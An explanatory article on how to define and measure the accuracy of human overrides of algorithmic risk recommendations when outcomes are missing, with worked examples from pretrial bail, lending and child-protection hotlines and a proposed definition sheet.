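# Measuring the accuracy of human overrides of algorithms when outcomes are missing

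## Why the outcome of many overrides is never seen

Courts, banks and public agencies often give their staff an algorithm's recommendation and leave the final decision to a person. A bail judge reads a risk score and a suggestion to release or detain. A loan officer sees a predicted chance of default, and a child-abuse hotline worker sees a score for the reported family. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an *override*. Institutions keep a person in charge partly because they hope the person has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. The worry is that overrides bring back the errors and prejudices that they adopted the algorithm to reduce.

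To find out which of the two happens, a researcher would compare the outcome of each override with the outcome had the person followed the algorithm. For a large share of overrides, nobody can make this comparison directly, because the decision to override also determines whether there is an outcome to observe.

Much of the research concerns pretrial bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population living in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for such decisions. The judge may release the defendant outright, release them with conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or detain them. Because the law presumes defendants innocent, judges should detain only those most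 likely to miss their court date or commit a new crime.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied one of the longest-running of these systems, in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and parole status. It produces one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It then sorts each score into one of six bands and uses a fixed rule to turn the bands into a recommendation. The tool recommends release without conditions in about 25% of cases, release with regular check-ins by phone or in person in another 59%, and detention in about 16%. Judges are free to disagree, and they overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including about 12% of the release recommendations and more than half of the detention recommendations.

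### Recommendation, decision and misconduct potential

Let A be the algorithm's recommendation, with A = 1 for release and A = 0 for detention, and let D be the judge's decision, coded the same way. In a *harsh override* (A = 1, D = 0), the judge detains someone the algorithm would release. In a *lenient override* (A = 0, D = 1), the judge releases someone the algorithm would detain.

The remaining quantity is *misconduct potential*, written Y*. It equals 1 if the defendant, once released, would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends, and 0 if not. Every defendant has a Y*, including one who never leaves jail. The court's files hold a different variable, Y, which Angelova and colleagues write as the product Y = D × Y*. D is 1 for a released defendant, so Y equals Y*, and 0 for a jailed defendant, so Y is 0 whatever the value of Y*. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that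 the defendant was released and committed no misconduct, or that the defendant was in jail and had no opportunity to commit any.

This notation assumes that release is a single option, although judges can choose among several kinds. Angelova and colleagues count low cash bail as release and high cash bail as detention; a different cutoff changes which decisions count as overrides. If a defendant would turn up to court under supervision but not without it, then Y* depends on which kind of release is meant.

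A second assumption is that a defendant's conduct depends on whether they are released, not on who or what made the decision or on what happens in other people's cases. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a statistical framework for such evaluations, D'Amour (2025) calls this the central condition. Without it, the conduct of a defendant released by a judge would be no guide to what the same defendant would do if released by the algorithm alone.

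Bail has been a convenient case to study because only one of the two decisions leaves an outcome unknown. Anyone held in jail cannot miss court or commit a new offence outside, so we know what would have happened if a released defendant had been detained. For a detained defendant, we don't know what would have happened on release. (Y* leaves out the harm that detention does, for instance to jobs and families.) D'Amour's commentary uses the opposite coding, with 0 for the favourable decision and 1 for the refusal.

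### The four cells

Defendants fall into four groups, depending on the algorithm's recommendation and the court's decision. In an invented example with override rates close to those of the mid-Atlantic city, a court handles 1,000 defendants, and the algorithm recommends release for 800 and detention for 200.

| | Judge releases (D = 1) | Judge detains (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm recommends release (A = 1), 800 defendants** | Agreement: 700 defendants, 84 misconduct cases (12%) | Harsh override: 100 defendants, misconduct potential unknown |
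| **Algorithm recommends detention (A = 0), 200 defendants** | Lenient override: 100 defendants, 25 misconduct cases (25%) | Agreement: 100 defendants, misconduct potential unknown |

The judges in this court release 800 of the 1,000 defendants, a *release rate* of 80%, which is the same rate the algorithm would have produced by itself. They make 200 overrides, half of them harsh and half lenient. The court sees 109 misconduct cases, which is 13.6% of the people released and 10.9% of all defendants. Both denominators appear in the literature, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. Angelova and colleagues divide by the number released, while some computer-science work, as D'Amour describes it, calculates a "failure rate" by dividing by all defendants.

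The left column is complete because the court learns what happened after each of the 100 lenient overrides. The algorithm's warning came true in 25 of them. The right column is blank because the judges detained those 100 people against the algorithm's recommendation, and the court's records don't show how many would have broken the rules of their release. The number could be 60 or zero.

The blank in the lower right matters for whether the algorithm recommends detention too freely, though it involves no override because the judge and algorithm agreed. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this case as their example of how a system can look more accurate than it is. People who stayed in jail may have been harmless, but no recorded outcome would reveal the mistake.

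An analyst who tabulates Y from the court's data by type of override could wrongly conclude that the harsh overrides were faultless, and the error could go unnoticed. The table would list no misconduct among the 100 defendants with harsh overrides and 25 cases among the 100 with lenient ones. The harsh overrides have no recorded misconduct because multiplying by D sets Y to zero for every detained defendant. For the same reason, a judge who detained all 1,000 defendants would have no recorded misconduct.

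The same asymmetry affects what judges can learn from experience. Judges may hear about it when they release someone against the recommendation and things go wrong, but they hear nothing when they detain someone needlessly. Nothing in the file gives them reason to doubt that decision either. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended release in 84% of cases, and judges detained the person anyway in 12% of those, or about 10% of all cases. Since the overall override rate was 18%, more than half of the overrides were harsh ones, with no outcome to judge them by.

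### Why this differs from ordinary missing data

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict or is checked against. Labels are selective when which outcomes are observed depends on human decisions. Their main example is bail, and they tested their evaluation method, contraction, which relies on the most lenient decision-makers, on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. The statistical problem is older than the name. Liu, Molinari and Velez place it in the econometrics of selectively observed data, citing work by Heckman from 1979 and Manski from 1989.

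The outcomes hidden by overrides differ from an ordinary gap in the data, as the invented court shows. Suppose first that the judges had released all 800 defendants with a release recommendation, and that a flood then destroyed 100 of the files solely because of where they were shelved. The other 700 would be a fair sample, and their 12% misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for the lost ones.

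Suppose instead that the flood did the most damage to the shelf of drug cases. The surviving files would then contain too few drug cases, but the analyst could see this and correct for it by comparing drug cases only with other drug cases. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*. The term is slightly misleading, because it means only that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would be.

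The 100 harsh overrides are in neither situation. A judge chose to detain each of these people after seeing their recorded characteristics and also things the files leave out, such as what the defence lawyer argued at the hearing, how the defendant behaved, and whether a relative had come to court. Angelova and colleagues use the term *private information* for whatever is available to the judge but not to the algorithm. If this information influenced the judge's decision and is also related to the defendant's conduct, then two people with identical files, one released and one detained, may differ in the conduct the analyst wants to measure. D'Amour calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles". Because of them, an analyst cannot fill in the missing outcomes from the files alone without bias.

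We cannot assume that private information improves judges' decisions. A defendant's strong ties to the neighbourhood, which counsel might bring up in mitigation, probably help predict whether he will come back to court. But private information can also include the defendant's appearance, and even whether the local football team won that week, which other researchers have linked to judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues' estimates suggest that some judges use private information well, but that a larger number add noise when they try.

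The size of the resulting error follows from a short calculation. Among the 800 defendants with a release recommendation, the judges released 87.5% and detained 12.5%. Write q for the unknown misconduct rate that the detained group would have had. The misconduct rate of the algorithm's whole release group is then

0.875 × 12% + 0.125 × q = 12% + 0.125 × (q − 12%).

The second term is the *selection bias* that comes from treating the 700 released as representative of all 800. In general, it equals the share of the group that the judges detained, multiplied by the difference in misconduct potential between the detained and the released. It is zero when the judges detain nobody in the group or when their choices are unrelated to Y*. Angelova and colleagues derive the same condition in their own notation.

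A naive comparison of the judges' 13.6% with the 12% recorded for the algorithm's release group suggests that the algorithm would have done better by 1.6 percentage points with the same number of people released. If the judges were shrewd and 40% of the people they detained would have offended or absconded, the algorithm's true rate would be 15.5%, and the judges would have done better. If they reacted to irrelevant things and only 4% of those they detained would have done so, the true rate would be 11%, and the algorithm's lead would be larger than 1.6 points. The court files are consistent with all of these possibilities. More data of the same kind would not narrow them down, because the outcomes of detained defendants would still be missing.

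A further obstacle arises when all judges would detain a certain kind of defendant, because no outcomes then exist for that kind of defendant. If judges disagree, some outcomes exist, though the defendants who were released may differ from those who were detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method uses cases where humans disagree, while *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses cases where they agree.

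Missing outcomes also affect the algorithm's recommendation. The mid-Atlantic city's tool is "locally validated", which means that its designers tested it on recent defendants whom the city's judges had released. That test includes few defendants of the types that judges seldom release, so the score used to evaluate a judge's override is least reliable for those defendants. Legally required documentation does not solve this problem. The European Union's AI Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy in high-risk systems, but Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may be wrong and may leave out the cases that matter most for policy.

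No court, bank or agency knows the true outcome of every case, so only a simulation can include them all. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), for instance, hides outcomes from the models during training, as a real agency's decisions would, and then scores the models against an "oracle" that holds the true outcome of every test case.

### Bail, lending and child protection

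Which outcomes are missing, and after which decisions, depends on the institution. In bail and lending, the outcome is seen after a lenient decision, while in child protection it is seen after a strict one.

| | Bail | Lending | Child-protection hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that produces an outcome | Release | Approval of the loan | Screening the report in for investigation |
| Override with no outcome | Harsh: the judge detains against a recommendation to release | Harsh: the officer refuses against a recommendation to approve | Lenient: the worker screens out against a recommendation to investigate |
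| Why there is no outcome | Misconduct cannot occur | This lender made no loan | Nobody investigated, so there is no finding |
| What may exist elsewhere | No record of the missing outcome | Repayment of another lender's loan | Later reports, injuries or hospital visits |

In bail decisions, the outcome is missing because it never happened. The defendant was in jail, so there is no record of whether he would have come to court if released. Researchers can only infer this from other people, by arguing that they resemble him.

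D'Amour recalls consulting, as a graduate student, for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending, where human loan officers had made the past decisions. When an officer had approved a loan on which the model predicted default, the repayment data showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to check. If we treat the officers' disagreements with the model as overrides, only the overrides that approved a loan could be checked.

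Unlike a defendant denied bail, a rejected loan applicant can go to another lender. If she gets a loan there and repays it, credit-bureau records may show it. This is evidence about her, but not quite the missing outcome, because the second loan may differ in size, interest and timing, and the applicants who find a second lender are a selected group. When a loan goes bad, the lender loses money and sees the loss, but refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant and does not appear in the lender's accounts. A lender that judges its officers by defaults alone will therefore find errors among their lenient overrides but none among the harsh ones.

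In child protection, unlike in bail, the outcomes of lenient overrides are the ones that go missing. A hotline worker who takes a call about a family either screens the report in, which leads to an investigation, or screens it out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of what the outcomes used in such systems measure, notes that some of them, such as placement in foster care, are recorded only for families that a worker has screened in. A harsh override, where the worker investigates a family the algorithm recommended screening out, therefore produces a finding, while a lenient override, where the worker screens out a family the algorithm recommended investigating, does not. A method built to recover the outcomes of harsh overrides in bail has to be adapted to lenient ones before a child-protection agency can use it.

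The missing outcome is also different in kind, because any harm in a screened-out family can continue even though the agency makes no finding. A child may later arrive at a hospital with an injury, or a teacher may call the hotline, and records of these events may give partial evidence of what was happening in the family. The absence of a later report is only weak evidence of safety, since the family may have no one around who would make one.

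Outcomes are partly missing even for screened-in cases. In bail, the outcome under detention was known by definition, because nobody in jail can miss court. In child protection, an investigation can help a family, frighten it, or lead to the child's removal, and any of these changes what happens next, so the outcome without an investigation is unknown. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this an *intervention effect*, where the decision affects the later outcome and only the outcome under the worker's actual decision is observed. The problem does not arise when the decision has no influence on the outcome being predicted, but child protection decisions have considerable influence on it.

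Suppose a child protection worker investigates a report that the algorithm recommended screening out, and the following year passes without another report. The override may have been unnecessary, or the visit may have prevented harm. The investigation's finding indicates whether there was a problem at the time of the visit, but not what would have happened to the child if nobody had visited. The agency therefore has a label for harsh overrides, but the label only partly measures whether they were correct.

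## Deciding what counts as an override

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. Parole officers in Georgia overrode 26% of the recommendations they received, based on the counts for 8,352 parolees in Assamidanov and Powell's *Striking a Balance* (2023). Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screened out 23% of the reports that the county's tool put in its highest-risk group (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*).

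These three percentages measure different things, so ranking them is not enough to conclude that parole officers respect their algorithm least. The judges' figure covers first bail hearings and a choice between jail and release. The Georgia figure covers a choice among three levels of supervision, and only for parolees whose risk scores were close to the boundary between two levels, where we would expect the most disagreement. The hotline figure leaves out families that the tool rated as lower risk.

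Lenders have the same problem, and US bank regulators have tried to define the term. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), in text dating from March 2007, defines an override as approving or denying an applicant "contrary to a system's recommendations or guidelines". A *low-side override* approves someone who fails the system's criteria, and a *high-side override* declines someone who passes them. In bail, these are called lenient and harsh overrides. "High" and "low" refer to the applicant's credit score, where high usually means safe. In bail a high score means high risk, so the credit terms would be reversed.

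### Whose override

Angelova and colleagues reproduce the report that a judge received on a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The tool scored the defendant 4 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, and it recommended release with in-person check-ins. A pretrial services officer, who works for the agency that runs the tool, recommended a harsh override. The officer noted a threat to a victim, witness or the community and signs of mental illness, and added that the defendant was already on pretrial release for similar charges.

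When the algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and an officer recommends detention, the judge overrides one of the two recommendations whatever she decides. The analyst has to choose which one to measure the judge against.

Officers in this city recommend overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly all of them towards detention, and need a supervisor's approval to recommend one. The judges' 18% is a separate count, because an officer's recommendation doesn't bind the judge, and judges often override the algorithm when no officer has suggested it. Adding the two figures would count some defendants twice, and subtracting one from the other would be valid only if judges always accepted the officers' advice.

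In Georgia, the parole officer sets the supervision level, so an officer's override is the final decision. In the mid-Atlantic paper, the officer only gives advice. Both papers use the words "officer" and "override", so a reader could mistake the 8% and the 26% for measures of the same behaviour.

When overrides need a supervisor's approval, the final decisions show only the approved ones. At the Allegheny hotline, a worker who wants to screen out a report in the top group must get a supervisor to agree. If the supervisor refuses, the county investigates, and the file shows a decision in line with the tool even though the worker disagreed with it. To find out how often workers disagreed, the analyst would also need a record of the refused requests.

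### Which recommendation

A risk score is a prediction, and someone has to decide what action should follow from it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) makes this distinction using a change in Kentucky's bail system. Before June 2011, judges received a prediction that a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of pretrial misconduct, with no recommended action. That month, a new policy began recommending no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who set money bail for a low-risk defendant in May 2011 may have ignored the prediction, but did not override a recommendation. The same order in July was an override, even though risk was calculated the same way. High-risk cases came with no such recommendation, so leniency toward a high-risk defendant was not an override either.

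The Allegheny tool also can only recommend screening a report in. For each child in a report, it predicts the chance that someone will call the hotline about the child again and the chance that the county will place the child outside the home. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool adds a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker then needs the supervisor's approval to screen the report out. A family can therefore have a displayed score of 20 from the repeat-call prediction and no flag. An analyst who treats every displayed score of 18 or more as a recommendation to investigate would record overrides that are not overrides under the county's rule.

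Reports without a flag raise a larger problem. After the county introduced the tool, workers screened in 49% of these reports. An analyst who takes the absence of a flag to mean "screen out" would count all of these decisions as harsh overrides. The county's rule defines only lenient overrides. Under that rule, none of these decisions are overrides, because the tool gave no recommendation and left the decision to the worker.

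The analyst also has to compare the decision with the recommendation the person saw. In Allegheny, a technical fault sometimes caused the tool to display the wrong score. The 23% figure is based on the score the tool should have shown, so a few of the workers it counts never saw a flag.

Credit scoring systems don't always make a clear recommendation. The FDIC (2024) describes lenders that send applicants with middling scores to a person for review instead of using a single cut-off. It also describes lenders that use two scores, each with its own cut-off. An applicant who passes one and fails the other falls into a "gray area". If the system refers such an applicant to a loan officer without a recommendation, the officer's decision can't be an override. Once the lender decides which combinations of scores to approve, refusing an applicant with one of those combinations is a high-side override.

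In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge sees the band for each of the two scores but not the underlying points, which run up to 73 for missing court and 30 for a new arrest. Only the top band for a new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain. A defendant in the top band for missing court and the fifth band for a new arrest gets a recommendation of release, so detaining that person counts as a harsh override.

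### Conditions and money bail

The tool distinguishes release without conditions from release with check-ins, but Angelova and colleagues reduce both its recommendations and the judge's options to release or detention. They count a defendant as released if the judge let them go on a promise to return, set conditions such as supervision, or set money bail that the defendant then paid. They count a defendant as detained if the judge refused release or set money bail that went unpaid. They call these outcomes low and high bail, but they code money bail by whether the defendant paid it.

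Money bail in this city usually requires a 10% deposit. Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for each of two defendants whom the algorithm would release. One defendant's sister pays the $500 deposit, but the other defendant has nobody to pay it and stays in jail. The first case counts in the data as agreement with the algorithm and the second as a harsh override, although the judge made the same decision in both cases.

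There is a good argument for this coding, because a person who can't raise $500 is in jail whatever the judge intended. Its weakness is that the judge may not have wanted to detain anyone. Angelova and colleagues suggest that some judges detain low-risk people by mistake when they set bail. Whether bail was paid is the right thing to record for judging the system's results, but an analyst who wants to learn how a judge uses discretion also needs the order itself.

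The paid cases affect the override rate more because they are so common. Angelova and colleagues report that 83% of defendants were released at some point before trial, and that 37% of those released had received money bail at their first hearing, so about 31% of all defendants had money bail set and later left jail. Judges released at most about 9% of all defendants against a recommendation to detain, so at least 22% had a recommendation of release, received money bail and got out. Angelova and colleagues count all of these cases as agreements.

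The algorithm never recommends money bail, so ordering it for someone the algorithm would release is literally a departure from the recommendation. Counting these departures as overrides would raise this court's override rate from 18% to at least 40%. The rate would rise further if overrides included adding conditions when the algorithm recommended none. The algorithm recommends release without conditions for about a quarter of defendants, but at most 9% of all defendants received it, so judges imposed conditions or something stricter on many of the people it would have released without any.

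In Kentucky the same order would count as an override whether or not the defendant paid, because the policy recommended against money bail itself. If a defendant is recommended for release and pays a $500 deposit, the case counts as agreement in the other study and as a harsh override in Kentucky.

Because Georgia has three supervision levels, researchers must also decide how far a decision has to depart from the recommendation to count as an override. Scores of 1 to 5 lead to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high, and 9 or 10 to specialised. Officers can depart in either direction from a recommendation of high supervision, but only upwards from standard and only downwards from specialised. The share of harsh and lenient overrides therefore depends partly on how many parolees fall at each level. Assamidanov and Powell counted 1,254 harsh and 941 lenient overrides, but the same officers could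 have produced a different balance in a sample with more parolees near the top boundary.

### Decisions that a rule has already made

Sometimes the person who appears to override the algorithm has no choice, so the case is not evidence about their judgment. Angelova and colleagues dropped 2,144 cases in which a hold from another authority, known as a detainer, would have prevented the judge from releasing the defendant. If the algorithm had recommended release in all of them, counting them as harsh overrides would have raised the overall rate from 18% to about 22%.

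Fogliato and colleagues made a similar exclusion. They left out calls that Allegheny County must investigate by law, including those about bodily injury and sexual abuse, along with reports on families already under investigation. But a supervisor can approve an exception to the flag that the county calls a "mandatory screen-in", so an analyst who excluded flagged calls because of that label could remove the decisions she wants to study.

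The FDIC's chapter on underwriting counts a refusal as a high-side override if it is based on rules that the bank's management has established or authorised. But many automated systems contain rules as well as a score, and a bank might have a rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. If that rule is in the system, refusing a bankrupt applicant with a high score follows the system's recommendation. If a clerk applies it by hand afterwards, the refusal is an override. The FDIC's *Glossary* counts declining anyone who scores above the cut-off as a high-side override, so the bankrupt applicant would count in both cases. The glossary defines *exceptions* separately as anything outside the bank's policy guidelines, but the chapter on scoring describes overrides as a type of exception.

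When measuring accuracy, the analyst should distinguish decisions that a person could have made differently from those they could not. A policy of refusing every bankrupt applicant deserves its own evaluation, but its results should not count toward the loan officer's record. The analyst should leave rule-driven departures from the algorithm out of the main rate but keep them in a separate column, because the defendants and applicants concerned still received a different decision from the one the algorithm proposed.

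### Cases and stages

The published override rates for the mid-Atlantic court are 12% for recommendations to release, 54% for recommendations to detain and 18% for both together. The combined rate is closer to 12% because the tool recommended release for most defendants. If it had recommended release and detention equally often, and judges had overridden each kind of recommendation at the same rate as before, the combined rate would have been 33%. An agency can therefore change its overall override rate by moving the algorithm's threshold, even if its staff respond to each kind of recommendation as before.

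Researchers also remove cases for practical reasons, sometimes in large numbers. To get their 37,855 cases, Angelova and colleagues dropped 12,848 records, mainly to keep only the first bail hearing in each case, and another 646 with missing scores or case details. They left out 230 cases heard by judges with fewer than 100 cases each. In Allegheny, about 7% of reports had no displayed score and so no recommendation to follow or reject. Assamidanov and Powell began with over 25,000 parolees and kept the 8,352 near a boundary. These parolees are more alike, which helps with estimating effects, but their 26% override rate is for borderline cases and may be well above the rate for Georgia as a whole.

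The FDIC expects override rates to rise temporarily when a bank adopts a new scoring system that its staff don't yet trust. A rate from the first six months is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate in later years.

An analyst could record the decision at any of several stages in a defendant's case. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool makes its recommendation, the officer may add one, and the judge usually settles on an order from the written report before the hearing, where the defendant appears by video from the jail for less than five minutes. Afterward, the family may or may not raise the bail money, and a later hearing may change the terms. Angelova and colleagues assign each case to the judge at the first hearing but count a defendant as released if they got out at any time before trial, including a few whom the judge had at first refused to release at all.

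Counting defendants as released if they get out at any point before trial is reasonable for studying misconduct, since anyone who gets out can miss court. But it can attribute one judge's decision to another. If the first judge detains a defendant and a second judge releases them three weeks later, the data show a release by the first judge. An analyst studying the first judge's discretion would instead record whether the defendant was detained or released at the end of the first hearing. Some defendants recorded as detained would then also have recorded misconduct, because they were released later.

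### Recounting the 1,000 defendants

In the previous section's hypothetical court, judges made 100 harsh and 100 lenient overrides among 1,000 defendants, which is an override rate of 20% under the coding that Angelova and colleagues use.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 harsh overrides were defendants held because they could not pay their bail. An analyst who thinks that setting bail is a form of release will not count these 40, and the number of overrides falls from 200 to 160, or 16%. Suppose also that 200 of the 700 defendants counted as agreements to release had to pay money bail to get out. An analyst who thinks that any money bail contradicts a recommendation to release will count these 200 as harsh overrides and keep the 40 who could not pay, which raises the total to 400, or 40%.

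In the last row of the table, the recommendation changes instead. Suppose officers advised detention for 80 of the 800 people the algorithm would have released, and judges detained 50 of the 80 and released the other 30. Measured against the officers' revised recommendations, the 50 detentions become agreements and the 30 releases become lenient overrides.

| Definition | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides | Override rate |
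|---|---|---|---|
| Jail against release, with unpaid bail as jail and paid bail as release | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Same, but defendants held on unpaid bail don't count | 60 | 100 | 16% |
| As in the first row, but paid bail counts as a harsh override | 300 | 100 | 40% |
| As in the first row, but against the officers' revised recommendations | 50 | 130 | 18% |

Every row has the same people in jail and the same people at home. The choice between the algorithm's recommendation and the officer's still matters, even though the overall override rate in the last row, 18%, is close to the original 20%. Between the two, 80 defendants change category and the number of harsh overrides halves. Two studies can therefore report similar override rates without having counted the same decisions as overrides.

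The definition also affects which outcomes are missing. In the first row, none of the 100 harsh overrides has a recorded outcome. In the third row, 200 of the 300 do, because those defendants paid bail and went home. But these outcomes show how people behaved after paying bail, and the algorithm had recommended releasing them without it. The outcomes show what would have happened under the algorithm's recommendation only if paying bail doesn't affect conduct. Angelova and colleagues believe it doesn't, based on other researchers' work, but analysts should state this assumption openly.

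In the second row, the 40 people held on unpaid bail move into the agreement cell, which adds 40 missing outcomes to that cell. If the analyst instead drops them from the data, the rate becomes 160 out of 960, or 16.7%. "Not counting" a group can mean either moving it to the agreement cell or dropping it, and a paper should explain which.

### Why agreement does not show use

A low override rate could mean that staff rely on the algorithm, or equally that they would have made the same decisions without it. In the invented court, the judges and the algorithm agreed on 800 of 1,000 cases. If the judges had ignored the algorithm and released 80% of defendants by lottery, they would still have agreed with it on about 680 (640 releases and 40 detentions). In a court that releases most people, most agreement occurs because both sides usually choose release.

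For Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues could calculate which reports the tool would have flagged in the period before workers had it. Workers screened in 65% of those reports without seeing a score, and 77% of comparable reports after the tool arrived. Someone who saw only the 77% figure might credit the tool with all of that agreement, but the increase was 12 points. A general shift in the county's practice could also have caused the increase. To check, the researchers compared 2015 with the first part of 2016, both before the tool, and found similar screening rates across the range of scores.

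Another way to look for an influence is to compare people on either side of a threshold. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points when the recommendation switches from release to detention. This is good evidence that judges respond to the recommendation for defendants near the line, but it doesn't show whether they respond to it for the many defendants far below the line, whom they would probably release anyway. The 82% agreement rate doesn't measure this influence, because agreement can be high even when the release rate doesn't fall at the threshold.

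Albright's study shows that a recommendation can also change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the defendant. After the Kentucky policy began, judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail even for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk. Albright argues that judges risk less blame for a visible mistake when they follow the recommendation, because they can share the blame with whoever designed it. On this account, judges sometimes agree with the algorithm to protect themselves from criticism, so their agreement doesn't always show confidence in the prediction.

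An override also isn't good evidence that staff ignored the algorithm. A judge who meant to detain a defendant without bail might see a recommendation of release and set bail at $5,000 instead. If the defendant can't pay, the data show a harsh override, even though the recommendation made the judge more lenient. To learn whether staff used the algorithm, we need to know what they would have decided without it, and we can't get that from a count of agreements.

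### A definition sheet

Regulators ask for override reports without settling what counts as an override. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, warned banks about "excessive overrides" and told them to review how overrides performed, but its bulletin did not say how many were excessive. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score, and tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides. A bank that counts overrides narrowly will appear to comply better than one that counts them broadly.

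An analyst can avoid much of this confusion by writing down the definition before counting. The sheet below lists each choice on its own line, with the answers for the mid-Atlantic court in the right-hand column. Where two answers are defensible, as with money bail, it is best to count both ways and publish both results.

| Item | What to write down | Entry for the mid-Atlantic court |
|---|---|---|
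| Decision-maker | The person whose decision counts, and anyone who advises or must approve | Bail judge; officers' override recommendations (about 8% of cases) recorded separately |
| Recommendation | The exact output, the rule behind it, and whether the person saw it | Release or detain; detain only in the top band for a new arrest; printed in the judge's report |
| Cases with no recommendation | How to treat missing scores, review bands and one-way flags | Cases with missing risk scores left out |
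| Decision and stage | The event that fixes the decision, and its date | Release at any time before trial, assigned to the judge at the first hearing |
| Options in between | Which conditions and payments count as following the recommendation | Supervision and paid bail count as release; unpaid bail counts as detention |
| Direction | What makes an override harsh or lenient | Harsh: detained against a release recommendation. Lenient: released against a detention recommendation |
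| Decisions fixed by a rule | Laws, holds and policies that remove the choice, with the number of cases | 2,144 cases with a detainer left out |
| Cases in the denominator | Period, exclusions and the number remaining | October 2016 to March 2020; first hearings; judges with at least 100 cases; 37,855 cases |
| Rates | One for each type of recommendation, and one overall | 12% of release, 54% of detention, 18% overall |
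| Recorded outcomes | Which of the four cells have outcomes, and under what conditions | Missed court or new arrest, for released defendants only |
| Alternative count | The rate under the most plausible other definition | At least 40% if money bail counts as departing from a release recommendation |
| Evidence of use | What is known about decisions without the recommendation | Release rate falls by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switches to detention |

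## Deciding what makes an override accurate

Suppose a court's policy is to release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 25%, and a judge releases a defendant whose true chance is 20%, against the algorithm's recommendation. The release is right under the policy, but there is a 20% chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which would make the release look like a mistake. Detaining this defendant would have been wrong under the policy, but if the defendant would have absconded after release, the detention would look correct even in a complete record of counterfactual outcomes.

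Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that scoring decisions by their outcomes is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. He proposes measuring how closely someone's choices follow from their own beliefs and values, which requires no outcome data. For overrides, this would not show whether the decisions were correct, which is what the institution most wants to know. A judge who always believed that people without a telephone abscond could score well for consistency and still detain the wrong people.

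Accuracy is therefore a property of groups of overrides. If a judge releases 100 people who each have a 20% chance of misconduct, we should expect about 20 misconduct cases, but chance will often produce anything from 12 to 28. The 25 cases among the invented court's 100 lenient overrides are compatible with a true rate of 20% or 30%. With 1,000 releases at the same 20% risk, the likely range of observed rates narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%. Some of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study heard little more than 100 cases, so Angelova and colleagues mostly report the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm and avoid grading individuals.

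### Preference and skill

A judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more or fewer people than its designers did. She might also override it because she thinks it has ranked the wrong people highest, in which case she is claiming she can rank people better than it does.

In the model that Angelova and colleagues use, the judge estimates each defendant's risk and releases everyone at or below a personal threshold. The algorithm does the same with its score and a threshold chosen by its designers. If the judge and the algorithm rank defendants identically but have different thresholds, their decisions will differ for everyone who falls between the two thresholds.

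It is hard to tell preference from skill by looking at decisions alone. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City arrests and found that judges released 48.5% of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%. The judges probably weren't picking out the safer members of this group, since 56.3% of those they released missed court. They may have misjudged the risk, or they may have understood it and thought jail too harsh a way to prevent it.

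### The same-rate comparison

Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Their measure is

ΔM = M_j − M_s(j).

Here M_j is the misconduct rate among the defendants judge j releases, and M_s(j) is the rate among those the algorithm would release at s(j), the score cutoff at which it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. The judge's discretion makes decisions more accurate on average if ΔM is negative and less accurate if ΔM is positive.

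A judge who differs from the algorithm only in how many people she releases gets a score of zero. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge releases 700 by detaining the 300 with the highest risk scores. She has made 100 harsh overrides. If we tighten the algorithm until it also releases 700, it releases the same 700 people, so the two misconduct rates are equal and ΔM = 0. An analyst who instead compared her 700 with the algorithm's original 800 would credit her with skill, because her group will have a lower misconduct rate if the risk scores have any predictive value.

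A judge could also get ΔM = 0 by ranking defendants quite differently from the algorithm but equally well, so a zero doesn't prove that she followed its ranking. The comparison also changes which decisions count as disagreements. The strict judge overrode 100 of the recommendations she received, but she agrees with the tightened algorithm about every defendant. ΔM measures how well she ranks defendants, not whether detaining those 100 people was worthwhile, which depends on how many people the court ought to release.

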